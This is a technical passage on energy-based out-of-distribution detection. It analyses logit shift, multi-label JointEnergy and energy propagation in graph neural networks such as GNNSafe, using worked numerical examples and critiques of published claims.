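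Shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change them, which is why removing the shift made training more stable. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and ten equal to 128. The first class should get a probability of about 0.142, but if the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128, it gets 0.091. Rounding errors of this size are less likely when the logits are close to zero. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces the discovery of this instability to the training of PaLM, a large language model from Google. A common countermeasure, the z-loss, adds a small multiple of the squared log-sum-exp to the training loss. The log-sum-exp is the negative energy score, so many language model developers already penalise extreme energies, though for numerical reasons and not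 to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The evidence is weaker for graph networks. Yang and colleagues say that logit shift is the direct cause of extreme node scores and that the lack of bounds is the root cause. They support this with two propositions, that adding a constant to all of a node's logits leaves its class probabilities unchanged and that a large enough constant can make its score arbitrarily high or low. Both are true of every softmax classifier, including one with hardly any shift, so they show that large shifts are possible but not that trained graph networks produce them. The cancellation result suggests that a network trained by plain gradient descent with weight decay should have little shift, and the language-model results suggest that Adam could add more.

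A shift common to all nodes is harmless, so only the variation in $\bar w \cdot h$ between nodes matters. Language models usually normalise the final feature vector, so $\bar w \cdot h$ varies mainly with the vector's direction. In a graph convolutional network without this normalisation, feature vectors also differ in length, partly because of node degree, so the same $\bar w$ can produce more variation. Anyone with a trained network can check this by computing each node's mean logit and KL term and comparing their spread across nodes.

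### Does energy track how common an input is?

Before Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already found a use for the freedom to shift logits. They called it an "extra degree of freedom" and used it to model the probability density of the inputs, which says how common inputs of a given kind are. Their model defines

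$$\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs. $Z$ is a single number for the whole network, so ranking inputs by this density is the same as ranking them by negative energy.

The formula gives any classifier with finite $Z$ a density over inputs, but that density need not resemble the true one. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits, and varying that constant between inputs, changes the density but not the cross-entropy. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore added a second training term for $\log p(x)$. This term raises the negative energy score on training images and lowers it on images that the network generates. They generate each image by starting from an earlier generated image or random noise and taking twenty small, slightly random steps towards a higher score. Without these images, the network could raise the score everywhere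 and still not learn which inputs are common.

The extra training regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart runs with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained only as a classifier.

Liu and colleagues avoid this procedure but still claim that the energy of an ordinary classifier is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". Cross-entropy alone cannot guarantee that. For any classifier whose energy matched the density, there are others with the same loss and any other energies. The claim therefore needs a further assumption about which of these classifiers training tends to find. Their gradient argument does not supply it, because it covers only training images and not how energy should vary across other inputs. In their survey, Cai and colleagues also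 separate the two approaches for graphs, distinguishing energies computed from a classifier's logits, as in the detector of Wu and colleagues, from DeGEM, which explicitly fits an energy model to ID data.

Grathwohl and colleagues' results also cast doubt on density as the reason energy works. Even though their network was trained to model density, its negative energy score reached an AUROC of only 67% with SVHN as the OOD set, 67% with CIFAR-100 and 75% with CelebA, a set of face photographs. The same network's softmax confidence reached 89%, 87% and 79%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the energy of an ordinary classifier with no density training did far better on SVHN, with an AUROC of 90.96%, although the comparison is rough because the architectures were related but not identical.

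A model designed to assign densities can also fail as a detector. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for every image. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN, meaning it almost always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. A plain classifier's energy can be a useful score without tracking density, and tracking density would not necessarily make it more useful.

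### Scores far from the training data

ReLU networks can also produce extreme energy scores far from the training data. A short derivation shows this by extending Hein and colleagues' theorem about softmax confidence to energy. Both results assume that no two classes have logits that depend on the input in exactly the same way within any linear region.

Far enough along a straight line away from the origin, each logit is a constant plus a slope times the distance. The logit with the largest slope eventually determines the negative energy score. Suppose the three logits at distance $\alpha$ are $1 + 0.3\alpha$, $1 - 0.1\alpha$ and $-0.2\alpha$. At a distance of 10 they are (4, 0, −2), and the score is about 4.02. At a distance of 100 they are (31, −9, −20), and the score is 31, which makes the farther input look much more like in-distribution data.

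Subtracting $0.5\alpha$ from all three logits leaves the probabilities the same at every distance, but at 100 the logits are now (−19, −59, −70) and the score is −19. The first network would accept the distant input and the second would reject it. Both networks have the same cross-entropy loss, so minimizing it does not favor either one.

Removing logit shift would make the negative energy score rise without limit along almost every line, which would hurt the detector. If the mean logit is zero everywhere, the slopes along a line sum to zero, so the largest slope is positive unless all of them are zero. The KL term in the identity above is therefore enough on its own to make the score unbounded. This also undermines the density interpretation when inputs are unbounded, because $Z$ becomes infinite if the score keeps rising over a whole region that extends to infinity.

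Features that record whether a word occurs in a paper can only be 0 or 1, so they have a fixed range, as pixel values do. A given network has a highest and a lowest score on such inputs, but both depend on its weights, and larger weights move them further apart.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and decay towards zero with distance. Far from all the training examples, every logit is therefore close to zero and the classes have nearly equal probabilities. The negative energy score approaches $\log C$ as the input moves further away.

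## How are energy scores combined across labels and across a graph?

A detector can add up the energy scores of several labels for one input, or average the scores of inputs that share edges in a graph. Researchers tried the sum over labels first, on photographs that show more than one object, and unbounded scores caused no obvious problems. Averaging over a graph also improved detection in its first tests, although many of those tests kept ID and OOD nodes in separate graphs.

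### Adding up the labels of one input

A multi-label classifier decides for each label separately whether it applies, so a photograph of a dog in a car can get both labels. It turns each logit $z_i$ into its own probability with the sigmoid function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + e^{z_i}},$$

and these probabilities need not sum to one. An input is OOD if none of the labels applies to it. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, give each label its own energy, $-\log(1 + e^{z_i})$, and add up the negative energies. They call the result JointEnergy:

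$$S_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\big(1 + e^{z_i}\big).$$

Every label adds a positive amount to this sum, so no label can lower the score. A logit of 2 adds about 2.13, and a logit of −3 adds about 0.05. A label that clearly applies adds roughly its own logit, while one that clearly does not apply adds almost nothing.

Since $1/(1 + e^{z_i})$ equals $1 - p_i$, the same score can also be written as

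$$S_{\text{joint}} = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - p_i).$$

If the labels are independent given the input, the product is the probability that none of them applies, meaning that the input is OOD as defined here. Wang and colleagues prefer to interpret the score as reflecting how likely the image would be if every label applied at once. That interpretation also assumes independence, and it is harder to relate to real photographs, which never show all the labels together.

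The second formula shows that JointEnergy depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it has no arbitrary offset. The sigmoid is a softmax over two logits, one of which is always zero, so adding 5 to $z_i$ changes the label's probability and the training loss as well as the score. The score still has no upper limit, because a label's contribution grows without bound as its probability approaches one.

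Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three sets of labelled photographs and took their OOD images from 20 other ImageNet classes. They compared the sum of the labels' energy scores with the largest score of any single label, the sum of the raw logits and the sum of the probabilities. The values are AUROC in per cent.

| Score | MS-COCO (80 labels) | PASCAL-VOC (20 labels) | NUS-WIDE (81 labels) |
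|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single label | 89.11 | 89.22 | 83.58 |
| Sum of logits | 61.81 | 72.68 | 51.75 |
| Sum of probabilities | 89.32 | 86.53 | 83.82 |
| JointEnergy | 92.70 | 91.10 | 88.30 |

On MS-COCO, using JointEnergy instead of the largest logit also cut FPR95 from 43.53% to 33.48%. Two photographs show why summing scores across labels can help. The largest score was 1.63 for a PASCAL-VOC photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person, and 2.14 for an OOD photograph that the network classified as a bird, so the maximum ranks them in the wrong order. The sums, 3.23 and 2.19, rank them correctly because the first photograph had substantial scores for several labels and the second for only one.

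Summing raw logits fails badly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of positive and negative numbers. Suppose a network with 80 labels gives a clear photograph of a dog a logit of 5 for "dog" and −8 for every other label. The logits sum to −627. An unfamiliar photograph with a logit of −3 for every label has a higher sum, −240, so it looks more familiar than the photograph of the dog.

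Summing the labels' probabilities limits each label's contribution to 1. This sum had a lower AUROC than JointEnergy on all three collections, by 3.4 to 4.6 points, although its FPR95 was better on PASCAL-VOC (38.57% against 41.01%). Limiting scores before combining them therefore does not necessarily improve detection. The bounded sum treats probabilities of 0.9 and 0.999 almost the same, and the difference between them apparently carried useful information.

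A sum over many labels could also go wrong because small contributions add up. If an unfamiliar photograph gets a logit of −2.5 for each of 80 labels, a probability of about 8% each, its JointEnergy is 6.3, higher than the 5.0 for the clear photograph of a dog. This does not seem to have happened often. If the small contributions had been mostly noise, keeping only the three highest-scoring labels should have helped, but it lowered AUROC on MS-COCO slightly, from 92.70% to 91.69%. *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection with spectral normalized joint energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later combined the label sum with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a network layer can stretch its inputs.

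Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ML-GOOD*, applied label energies to graph nodes with several labels, such as proteins with several functions. A graph convolutional network supplies the logits, and the score combines the labels of one node without averaging between nodes. With $E_i = -\log(1 + e^{z_i})$ for label $i$, it is

$$E_{\text{ML}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} E_i + \max_i E_i.$$

Cai and colleagues added the maximum because they feared that a mean alone would obscure labels with high energy. The maximum is the energy of the label with the smallest logit, which is the label that fits the node least. For logits (3, 1, −2), the label energies are about −3.05, −1.31 and −0.13. Their mean is −1.50, and adding the maximum gives −1.62. Most nodes probably have at least one label that clearly does not apply, which makes the maximum close to zero. ML-GOOD then ranks nodes almost exactly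 as JointEnergy would, because dividing a sum by a fixed number of labels does not change the order.

Cai and colleagues trained ML-GOOD with OOD exposure and compared it with six other methods, including GNNSafe++, the graph method described below. ML-GOOD had a higher AUROC than GNNSafe++ on PCG (95.31% against 90.05%) and HumLoc (82.07% against 75.10%). On OGB-Proteins and PPI, its AUROC was only 50.71% and 54.50%, and no competing method did better. Its FPR95 on HumLoc was 94.40%, about what guessing would give, although its AUROC there was much better than guessing. The six methods did not include JointEnergy or the mean without the maximum, so the experiments do not show whether the maximum helps.

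### Averaging the scores of linked nodes

GNNSafe, the method of Wu and colleagues, applies propagation to the energies from a graph convolutional network that they train in the usual way on labelled ID nodes. If $E^{(0)}$ is the list of initial energies, round $k$ computes

$$E^{(k)} = \alpha E^{(k-1)} + (1 - \alpha)\, D^{-1} A\, E^{(k-1)}.$$

The product $D^{-1}A\,E^{(k-1)}$ holds the mean energy of each node's neighbours, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the node's own energy. Wu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and two rounds of propagation. They modelled the method on label propagation, an older technique that spreads known class labels along the edges of a graph. Energy propagation requires no training and takes almost no time. The detector then accepts a node if its energy is at or below a threshold.

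The update works the same way on negative energy scores, since changing the sign of every input only changes the sign of the result. In an example with six papers in two triangles, papers A, B and C are ID and cite one another, and papers D, E and F are OOD and cite one another.

| Paper | Status | Initial score | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 6 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
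| B | ID | 5 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| C | ID | 2 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| D | OOD | 3 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| E | OOD | 1 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| F | OOD | 1 | 1.50 | 1.63 |

Paper C starts with a score of 2, and its neighbours have a mean of 5.5, so its new score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.75. Paper D falls from 3 to 2 in the same way. At first, C scored below D, so no threshold could separate the groups. After one round, a threshold of 3 separates them, and AUROC rises from 8/9 to 1.

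After two rounds with $\alpha = 0.5$, a node's score is the sum of three terms: a quarter of its initial score, half of the mean initial score of its neighbours, and a quarter of the score obtained by averaging over each neighbour's own neighbours and then averaging those means. The final score therefore depends on initial scores up to two edges away. Each initial score in turn depends on nodes up to two edges away, because the network has two layers, so a paper's final score can depend on papers four citations away.

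In the assumption that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions, "distribution" means the joint distribution of features, labels and graph structure, as Wu and colleagues explain in a footnote. Connected nodes therefore don't have to share labels or features. A genetics paper that cites a statistics paper would fit the assumption if both fields were in the training data, but a paper from a new field that cites mostly papers from familiar fields would not.

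### What averaging can and cannot do to the gap

Wu and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that propagation moves a node's energy towards the mean energy of its neighbours. Writing $m_i$ for that mean, the update for one node is

$$E_i^{(k)} = E_i^{(k-1)} + (1 - \alpha)\big(m_i - E_i^{(k-1)}\big),$$

so the energy covers a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the distance. If the neighbours' mean is lower, the node's energy falls, and if it is higher, the energy rises. (The inequality signs in the printed proof point the wrong way, but the proposition is correct.)

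They take this to imply that propagation can help widen the energy gap between ID and OOD nodes. The proposition alone does not guarantee that, because it holds for any numbers on any graph in which every node has a neighbour. This includes a graph where every OOD node has only ID neighbours, so that its score moves towards theirs.

Even in the favourable example above, propagation does not widen the gap between the group means. The ID papers have a mean score of 4.33 before and after propagation, and the OOD papers have a mean of 1.67. In any group with no edges to the outside, propagation preserves the mean score if each node is weighted by its degree. A node's degree times its neighbours' mean is the sum of its neighbours' scores. Adding these sums over the group counts each node's score once per neighbour, which gives the original degree-weighted total. The plain mean can change if well-connected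 nodes have unusual scores. For example, a hub with a high score raises the scores of many neighbours at once.

In the example, the spread within each group shrinks. Suppose all nodes in a group have the same expected score plus independent random errors, and each node has four neighbours. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one round multiplies the standard deviation of the errors by $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25/4}$, or about 0.56. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 72% would improve to about 85% with no change in the group means. Real gains should be smaller, because a graph network has already mixed the features of neighbouring nodes, so their errors are not independent.

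Averaging amplifies any existing difference between the groups. If OOD nodes score higher than ID nodes on average, the same calculation lowers an AUROC of 40% to about 33%.

Going by the model, propagation could also replace some of the mixing inside the network. Wu and colleagues tried GNNSafe on a network that classifies without using the edges. In one of their three Cora settings, this combination was competitive with GNNSafe on graph networks.

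### The graph test settings

Later work has reused many of the tests that Wu and colleagues assembled. They drew on five public datasets:

- Cora contains 2,708 papers on seven topics, joined by citations.
- Amazon-Photo contains 7,650 products, joined when customers often buy them together.
- Coauthor-CS contains 18,333 computer scientists, joined when they have written a paper together.
- Twitch-Explicit contains users of a video-streaming site in several regional graphs, joined when they follow each other. The classifier predicts whether a user streams mature content.
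- ogbn-Arxiv is a large citation graph of papers from 1960 to 2020.

The first three datasets have no natural division into ID and OOD, so Wu and colleagues created OOD nodes in three ways. In structure manipulation, the original graph is ID, and the OOD nodes belong to a new graph whose edges are randomly generated by a stochastic block model. This model puts nodes into groups and sets the chance of an edge between two nodes based on their groups. In feature interpolation, the OOD nodes' features are random blends of existing ones. In label leave-out, nodes from classes left out of training count as OOD.

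For Twitch, the German graph is ID and the Spanish, French and Russian graphs are OOD. For ogbn-Arxiv, papers from before 2015 are ID, and papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 are OOD.

These settings differ in whether ID and OOD nodes can influence each other. With structure manipulation, feature interpolation and Twitch, the OOD nodes are in a separate graph, so no edge joins an ID node to an OOD node. With label leave-out and ogbn-Arxiv, both kinds of node share a graph, and propagation can carry scores along the edges between them.

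### Results with and without propagation

All results in the table below use the same kind of two-layer graph convolutional network. Those in the last two columns also use OOD exposure during training. The values are AUROC in per cent.

| Setting | Plain energy | Propagation (GNNSafe) | Exposure only | Both (GNNSafe++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 71.73 | 87.52 | 75.88 | 90.62 |
| Cora, features | 86.15 | 93.44 | 88.15 | 95.56 |
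| Cora, left-out labels | 91.40 | 92.80 | 91.36 | 92.75 |
| Twitch | 51.24 | 66.82 | 84.50 | 95.36 |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 64.20 | 71.06 | 71.56 | 74.77 |

Without exposure, propagation raised AUROC in all five settings and in the six Amazon and Coauthor settings, where plain energy had already reached at least 93.81%. On Cora, the gains were much larger for separate OOD graphs (15.8 and 7.3 points) than for left-out labels (1.4 points), which fits the idea that propagation works best when all of a node's neighbours share its status. On Amazon, however, left-out labels brought the largest gain, 3.5 points, perhaps because the other two settings had less room for improvement.

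FPR95 improved too but often stayed high. It fell from 88.74% to 73.15% on Cora with structure manipulation, from 91.61% to 76.24% on Twitch, and from 90.80% to 87.01% on ogbn-Arxiv. A detector set to keep 95% of ID papers would still accept most of the OOD papers in ogbn-Arxiv.

The Twitch average hides large differences between regions. AUROC rose from 57.72% to 87.90% on the Russian graph, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain, and from 57.21% to 63.49% on the French one. On the Spanish graph it rose from 38.80% to only 49.07%, so the detector was still no better than guessing after propagation. The simple model of random errors predicts a fall on the Spanish graph, because its scores started in the wrong order. Something else must have moved the scores, possibly differences in how well connected the high-scoring users are. Scores broken down by degree would help to settle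 this, but Wu and colleagues do not report them.

On ogbn-Arxiv, the gain rose from 4.7 points for 2018 papers to 5.2 for 2019 and 10.7 for 2020. This may be because more of a recent paper's neighbours are also recent and therefore OOD.

The result was the opposite in a test where the edges carried no information about OOD status. In their survey of graph methods, Cai and colleagues generated artificial graphs and chose half of the nodes as OOD without regard to the edges. When the OOD nodes came from unseen classes, propagation lowered AUROC from 59.9% to 57.5% on graphs whose edges ignored class, and from 60.8% to 58.6% on graphs where linked nodes usually shared a class. *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Um, Lim and colleagues, 2025) criticises randomly selected OOD nodes as unrealistic because they ignore interactions between nodes. Placing the OOD nodes in a completely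 separate graph is the opposite extreme and is also unrealistic, at least for a detector that has to find a few unfamiliar papers or accounts in one large network.

### Adding known OOD nodes

GNNSafe++ combines propagation with the two-hinge energy loss that Liu and colleagues designed for images. Wu and colleagues apply this loss to energies after propagation, so training accounts for the averaging. They tried ID margins of −9, −7 and −5, and OOD margins from −4 to −1. The known OOD nodes came from Twitch's English-language graph and from ogbn-Arxiv papers published in 2015 and 2016.

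In the table, the effects of exposure and propagation vary by dataset. On Cora with structure manipulation, propagation alone helped much more than exposure alone, and exposure did not help with Cora's left-out labels. On Twitch, exposure alone raised AUROC by 33 points and propagation alone by about 16, and the two together reached 95.36%. The Twitch exposure graph was another region of the same site, so it may have closely resembled the OOD test graphs.

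Wu and colleagues argue in their Proposition 3 that penalising energies need not harm classification. Their proof starts with a network that has the best possible class probabilities and shifts each node's logits until its energy is on the right side of the margin. This shift does not change the cross-entropy, so both losses can reach their minimum together if the network is flexible enough to shift each node separately.

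The proposition's stronger claim, that any network which minimises the energy penalty also minimises the cross-entropy, is false. A node with logits (1, 1, 9) has an energy of about −9 and satisfies a margin of −7 even if its true class is the first. In practice, accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.40% to 70.18% on Twitch and from 75.80% to 76.10% on Cora with structure manipulation.

The freedom that makes the two losses compatible also allows a network to meet the margins by shifting logits instead of learning better class evidence. As with images, the hinges leave each group's scores unbounded on one side, and Yang and colleagues have reason to worry about any extreme score that enters a mean.

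*GOLD* (2025) builds on GNNSafe by using propagated energies in its own training objective. *What Information Matters?* (2026) still presents GNNSafe's propagation rule and two-margin penalty as the standard energy-based approach for graphs.

### What happens after many rounds

When Wu and colleagues tested GNNSafe++ on Cora with structure manipulation, AUROC rose and then fell as they increased the number of propagation rounds from 1 to 64. Intermediate values of $\alpha$, such as 0.5 or 0.7, worked best. A larger $\alpha$ uses less of the neighbours' information, while a smaller one can let that information outweigh the node's own score.

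They suggest that too many rounds smooth the energies until different nodes become indistinguishable. In a connected graph, this must eventually happen because every score converges to the degree-weighted mean of the initial scores. In the two triangles above, the ID papers converge to 4.33 and the OOD papers to 1.67.

The triangles also show why smoothing alone may not explain the decline on Cora. They stay perfectly separated after any number of rounds because no edge joins them. In the structure setting, the ID and OOD papers are also in separate graphs, so propagation cannot mix their scores. If each graph were connected, AUROC would end at 100% or 0%, depending on which graph had the higher degree-weighted mean.

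Cora contains small clusters of papers with no links to the rest, and the energies in each cluster converge to that cluster's mean, which may fall on the wrong side of the threshold. GNNSafe++ also trains on propagated energies, so changing the number of rounds changes both the trained network and the averaging. Running 1 to 64 rounds on one fixed network would separate these two explanations.

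## How can a few extreme scores spoil a combined score?

An extreme score does little harm when a detector scores each input separately, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. An average also depends on their size, so one node's extreme score can change how the detector classifies all of that node's neighbours. Yang and colleagues argue that such scores limit GNNSafe's performance. The arithmetic supports their argument, but they do not show how often extreme scores have this effect in trained networks.

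### Order and size

Neither AUROC nor FPR95, as Cai and colleagues define them, uses the distance between scores. In the earlier example with ID scores of 6, 5 and 4 and OOD scores of 4.5 and 2, raising the 6 to 6,000 leaves the AUROC at 5/6.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the score doesn't change AUROC or FPR95. One such function, $s/(1+|s|)$, maps every score to a value between −1 and 1. A detector that applies it to both the scores and the threshold makes the same decisions as before, but with a bounded score. The lack of bounds therefore cannot explain any failure when the detector judges each input separately.

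Giving an OOD input an extremely high score is a mistake, but one such mistake has a limited effect on AUROC. Each of $m$ OOD inputs is in a fraction $1/m$ of the pairs that AUROC compares, so it can lower AUROC by at most $1/m$. With 1,000 OOD inputs, that is 0.1 percentage points, whether the score is just above the ID scores or a million above them.

An average depends on the size of each score. The pair 1 and 9 has a higher mean than the pair 4 and 5 (5 versus 4.5), but after squeezing it has a lower one (0.70 versus about 0.82). Two detectors that agree on every individual input can therefore disagree when each averages its scores.

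A shift common to all nodes' scores remains harmless after propagation, because the averaging weights add up to one. Only shifts that differ between nodes can do damage. Without propagation, such a shift misplaces only the node that has it, but propagation passes part of it to the node's neighbours.

### The influence of one neighbour

Suppose a detector accepts nodes that score at least 5. An OOD node scores 2, and its four neighbours score 2, 3, 2 and 30. Before propagation, the detector correctly rejects the node. The neighbours' mean is 37/4 = 9.25, so one round with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the node a score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9.25 = 5.625, and the detector accepts it. If the last neighbour scored 3 instead of 30, the node would score 2.25.

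A node's neighbours share a weight of $1-\alpha$ equally, so each has a weight of $(1-\alpha)/d_i$, where $d_i$ is now the number of node $i$'s neighbours. If one neighbour's score rises by $\delta$, the node's new score rises by $(1-\alpha)\delta/d_i$. In the example the weight is 1/8, so a neighbour's score of 30 instead of 3 adds 3.375 to the node's new score. More neighbours or a larger $\alpha$ would make the weight smaller, but as long as it is above zero, a large enough $\delta$ can raise the new score by any amount.

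Nodes with few neighbours are the most exposed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a node's only neighbour has a weight of 1/2, while each of 20 neighbours has a weight of 1/40. Nodes with many neighbours can do the most damage, especially if those neighbours have few other edges. A node's total influence is the sum of its weights in its own new score and in its neighbours' new scores:

$$\alpha + \sum_{i \in N(j)} \frac{1-\alpha}{d_i}.$$

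This total is 1 if all nodes have the same degree. For a hub whose nine neighbours have no other edges, it is 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.

Hubs may also pass on the most extreme scores, since a graph convolutional layer can give them larger logits. Wu and colleagues use batch normalisation, but it rescales each feature by its spread over all nodes, so it does not put hubs and other nodes on the same scale.

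An extreme score on one node can make the detector wrongly accept its neighbours too. Suppose an OOD node scores 30 and the nodes around it are also OOD but score 2. Each node has four neighbours, and there are no triangles or other short loops. After one round of propagation, the extreme node scores 16 and its neighbours score 5.5 each, so the detector wrongly accepts five nodes instead of one. GNNSafe's second round lowers the extreme node to 10.75 but leaves its neighbours at 5.5. Nodes two edges away reach only about 2.4, so the detector still rejects them.

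Similarly, very low scores can make the detector reject ID nodes. If an ID node scores 8 and its neighbours score 8, 7, 8 and −20, its combined score falls to 4.375, and the detector rejects it.

Extreme scores in the right direction are harmless unless they spread along a cross edge, which connects an ID node to an OOD node. Otherwise, an ID node that scores 300 only helps the detector accept its ID neighbours, and an OOD node that scores −300 only helps it reject its OOD neighbours. The two-hinge loss of GNNSafe++ doesn't penalise such scores, but this flaw is less serious because they do harm only at cross edges.

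If the neighbour with a score of 30 in the first example is ID, its score is correct and the cross edge causes the error. If the neighbour is OOD, the classifier made an error and propagation spread it.

### When averaging still helps

Extreme scores can reduce the benefit of averaging without eliminating it. In the simple model of random errors described earlier, with four neighbours per node, one round of propagation raises AUROC from 72% to about 85%. Suppose now that there are no cross edges and that a random 1% of OOD nodes have scores so high that, after averaging, they and all their neighbours outrank every ID node.

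An OOD node is then unaffected only if it and its four neighbours all have ordinary scores, so about $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%, of OOD nodes end up above the ID nodes. Averaging still raises AUROC from about 71% to 81%, but the extreme scores lower it by about four points after propagation and by less than one before. In this model, propagation stops helping once about 4% of OOD nodes have extreme scores.

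Extreme scores could therefore have done damage even though Wu and colleagues measured improvements. Propagation might have raised AUROC further if the scores had been less extreme.

### Is the lack of bounds the root cause?

Yang and colleagues call the lack of bounds the root cause of extreme scores and logit shift the direct cause. Propagation then spreads these scores to other nodes, which they argue makes scores vary too much within the ID and OOD groups. They therefore add two training penalties that keep logits more even across nodes.

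The argument works only if we correct the sign confusion described earlier. An OOD node harms detection if its negative energy score is very high, because it then makes its neighbours look in-distribution. Very high energy would instead help the detector reject OOD neighbours.

Yang and colleagues' proof uses the fact that propagation moves a node's score towards its neighbours' mean. Wu and colleagues had counted this as a strength, taking it to mean that neighbours correct a node's mistakes, but Yang and colleagues took it to mean that neighbours spread their own mistakes. Both can happen, because the property gives only the direction of the change and holds whether the neighbours' mean is 2.1 or 9.25. Extreme scores are especially dangerous because a neighbour's weight is fixed while its score has no limit.

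The harm depends on how often extreme values occur, so "root cause" is too strong a description of the missing bounds. Normally distributed errors have no bounds either, yet averaging reliably reduces them because very large errors are so rare. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. A weighted average of independent Cauchy errors has exactly the same distribution as a single one, so propagation would leave AUROC unchanged if the scores in both groups had such errors. Independent errors would need even heavier tails before averaging them made detection worse.

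A bound on the scores prevents errors only if it is tight enough for the threshold and the number of neighbours. If scores could not exceed 10, the node in the first example would score 3.125 after one round, and the detector would reject it. But a node that scores 2 and has a single neighbour at 10 would rise to 6, and the detector would accept it.

Logit shift may also help identify OOD nodes. Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, treat energy's sensitivity to logit shift as an advantage. An unfamiliar node might give less evidence for every class, which would lower all its logits together and raise its energy without changing its softmax confidence.

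Suppose a network shifts the logits of ID nodes by between −1 and 1 and those of OOD nodes by between −6 and −4. Variation within each group adds noise, but the average difference of 5 between the groups helps detection. A fix that made all the shifts equal would remove both the noise and the difference.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues do not show which effect is larger in ordinary classifiers. They trained their OOD detector with known OOD examples and the margins from GNNSafe++, and a network can learn to meet such margins by shifting its logits. The training itself could therefore have caused a shift that separates the groups.

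### Does propagation increase the variance?

Yang and colleagues claim that extreme scores increase the variance within each group by influencing their neighbours. Propagation cannot widen the overall range of scores, because every new score is a weighted average of old ones.

Propagation also reduces independent errors of equal variance, as in the simple model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it halves their variance even at a node with only one neighbour.

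Variance can still rise when a hub has an extreme score. For example, suppose a graph consists of two separate stars, each with one hub joined to nine leaves. All 20 nodes score 0 except one hub, which scores $h$. After one round with $\alpha = 0.5$, that hub falls to $0.5h$, and each of its leaves rises to $0.5h$ because the hub is its only neighbour.

| | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
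| Extreme hub | $h$ | $0.5h$ |
| Each of its nine leaves | 0 | $0.5h$ |
| Each node in the other star | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all 20 scores | $0.05h$ | $0.25h$ |
| Variance | $0.0475h^2$ | $0.0625h^2$ |
| Variance weighted by degree | $0.1875h^2$ | $0.0625h^2$ |

The variance rises by almost a third even though the range halves. Further rounds change nothing, because all ten nodes in the affected star now have the same score.

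If both stars are OOD, propagation makes detection much worse. Suppose $h$ is 20 and all ID nodes are in another graph and score 5. Before propagation, one of the 20 OOD nodes scores higher than the ID nodes, so AUROC is 95% and FPR95 is 5%. After propagation, ten of the OOD nodes score 10, so AUROC falls to 50% and FPR95 rises to 50%.

If the star with the extreme hub is ID and the other is OOD, the same scores have the opposite effect. At first, the nine ID leaves tie with the OOD nodes at 0, and AUROC is 55%. After one round, every ID node scores 10 and every OOD node still scores 0, so AUROC is 100%. The overall variance rises exactly as before, but the variance within the ID star falls to zero.

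The degree-weighted variance, shown in the last row of the table, never increases in a graph where every node has neighbours. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so each node's new squared score is at most the same weighted average of the old squared scores. If we sum these averages over all nodes, weighting each node by its degree, every old square keeps its original weight, so the degree-weighted sum of squares cannot increase. The degree-weighted mean stays the same, so the variance cannot increase either.

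If all nodes have the same degree, the plain variance cannot increase either. Yang and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if the graph has unequal degrees and extreme scores on well-connected nodes, or cross edges that bring in scores from the other group. For a leaf attached to a hub, with independent errors and $\alpha = 0.5$, the variance of the leaf's score increases only if the hub's error variance is more than three times the leaf's.

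Even within a group, variance alone does not show how much detection has suffered. Dividing every score by ten divides the variance by a hundred but leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged. The spread matters only relative to the gap between the groups, and very high ID scores increase the spread without causing any ID nodes to be misclassified.

### What the plots show

Yang and colleagues give direct evidence in score histograms for Twitch and plots of individual nodes in Cora. The plots compare GNNSafe with a network trained using their penalties, after propagation in both cases. GNNSafe has more nodes with extreme scores and a wider spread in both groups. The plots do not separate the effect of propagation from differences between the two trained networks, or show whether a node's extreme score came from its own logits or from a neighbour.

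Wu and colleagues also published histograms comparing plain and propagated energy on Twitch and ogbn-Arxiv, and concluded from them that propagation separates the ID and OOD scores better. Histograms show how the whole distribution changes, so the separation can look better even if propagation causes some nodes to be misclassified as ID or OOD.

The Twitch histograms of Yang and colleagues are a poor example of the effect of a few extreme scores because they use the Spanish graph as OOD data. Plain energy did worse than guessing on that graph even before any averaging. Each of the $m$ OOD nodes can lower AUROC by at most $1/m$, so a few extreme nodes could not have put most pairs in the wrong order. A large share of the Spanish users must already have scored too high, or a large share of the German users too low.

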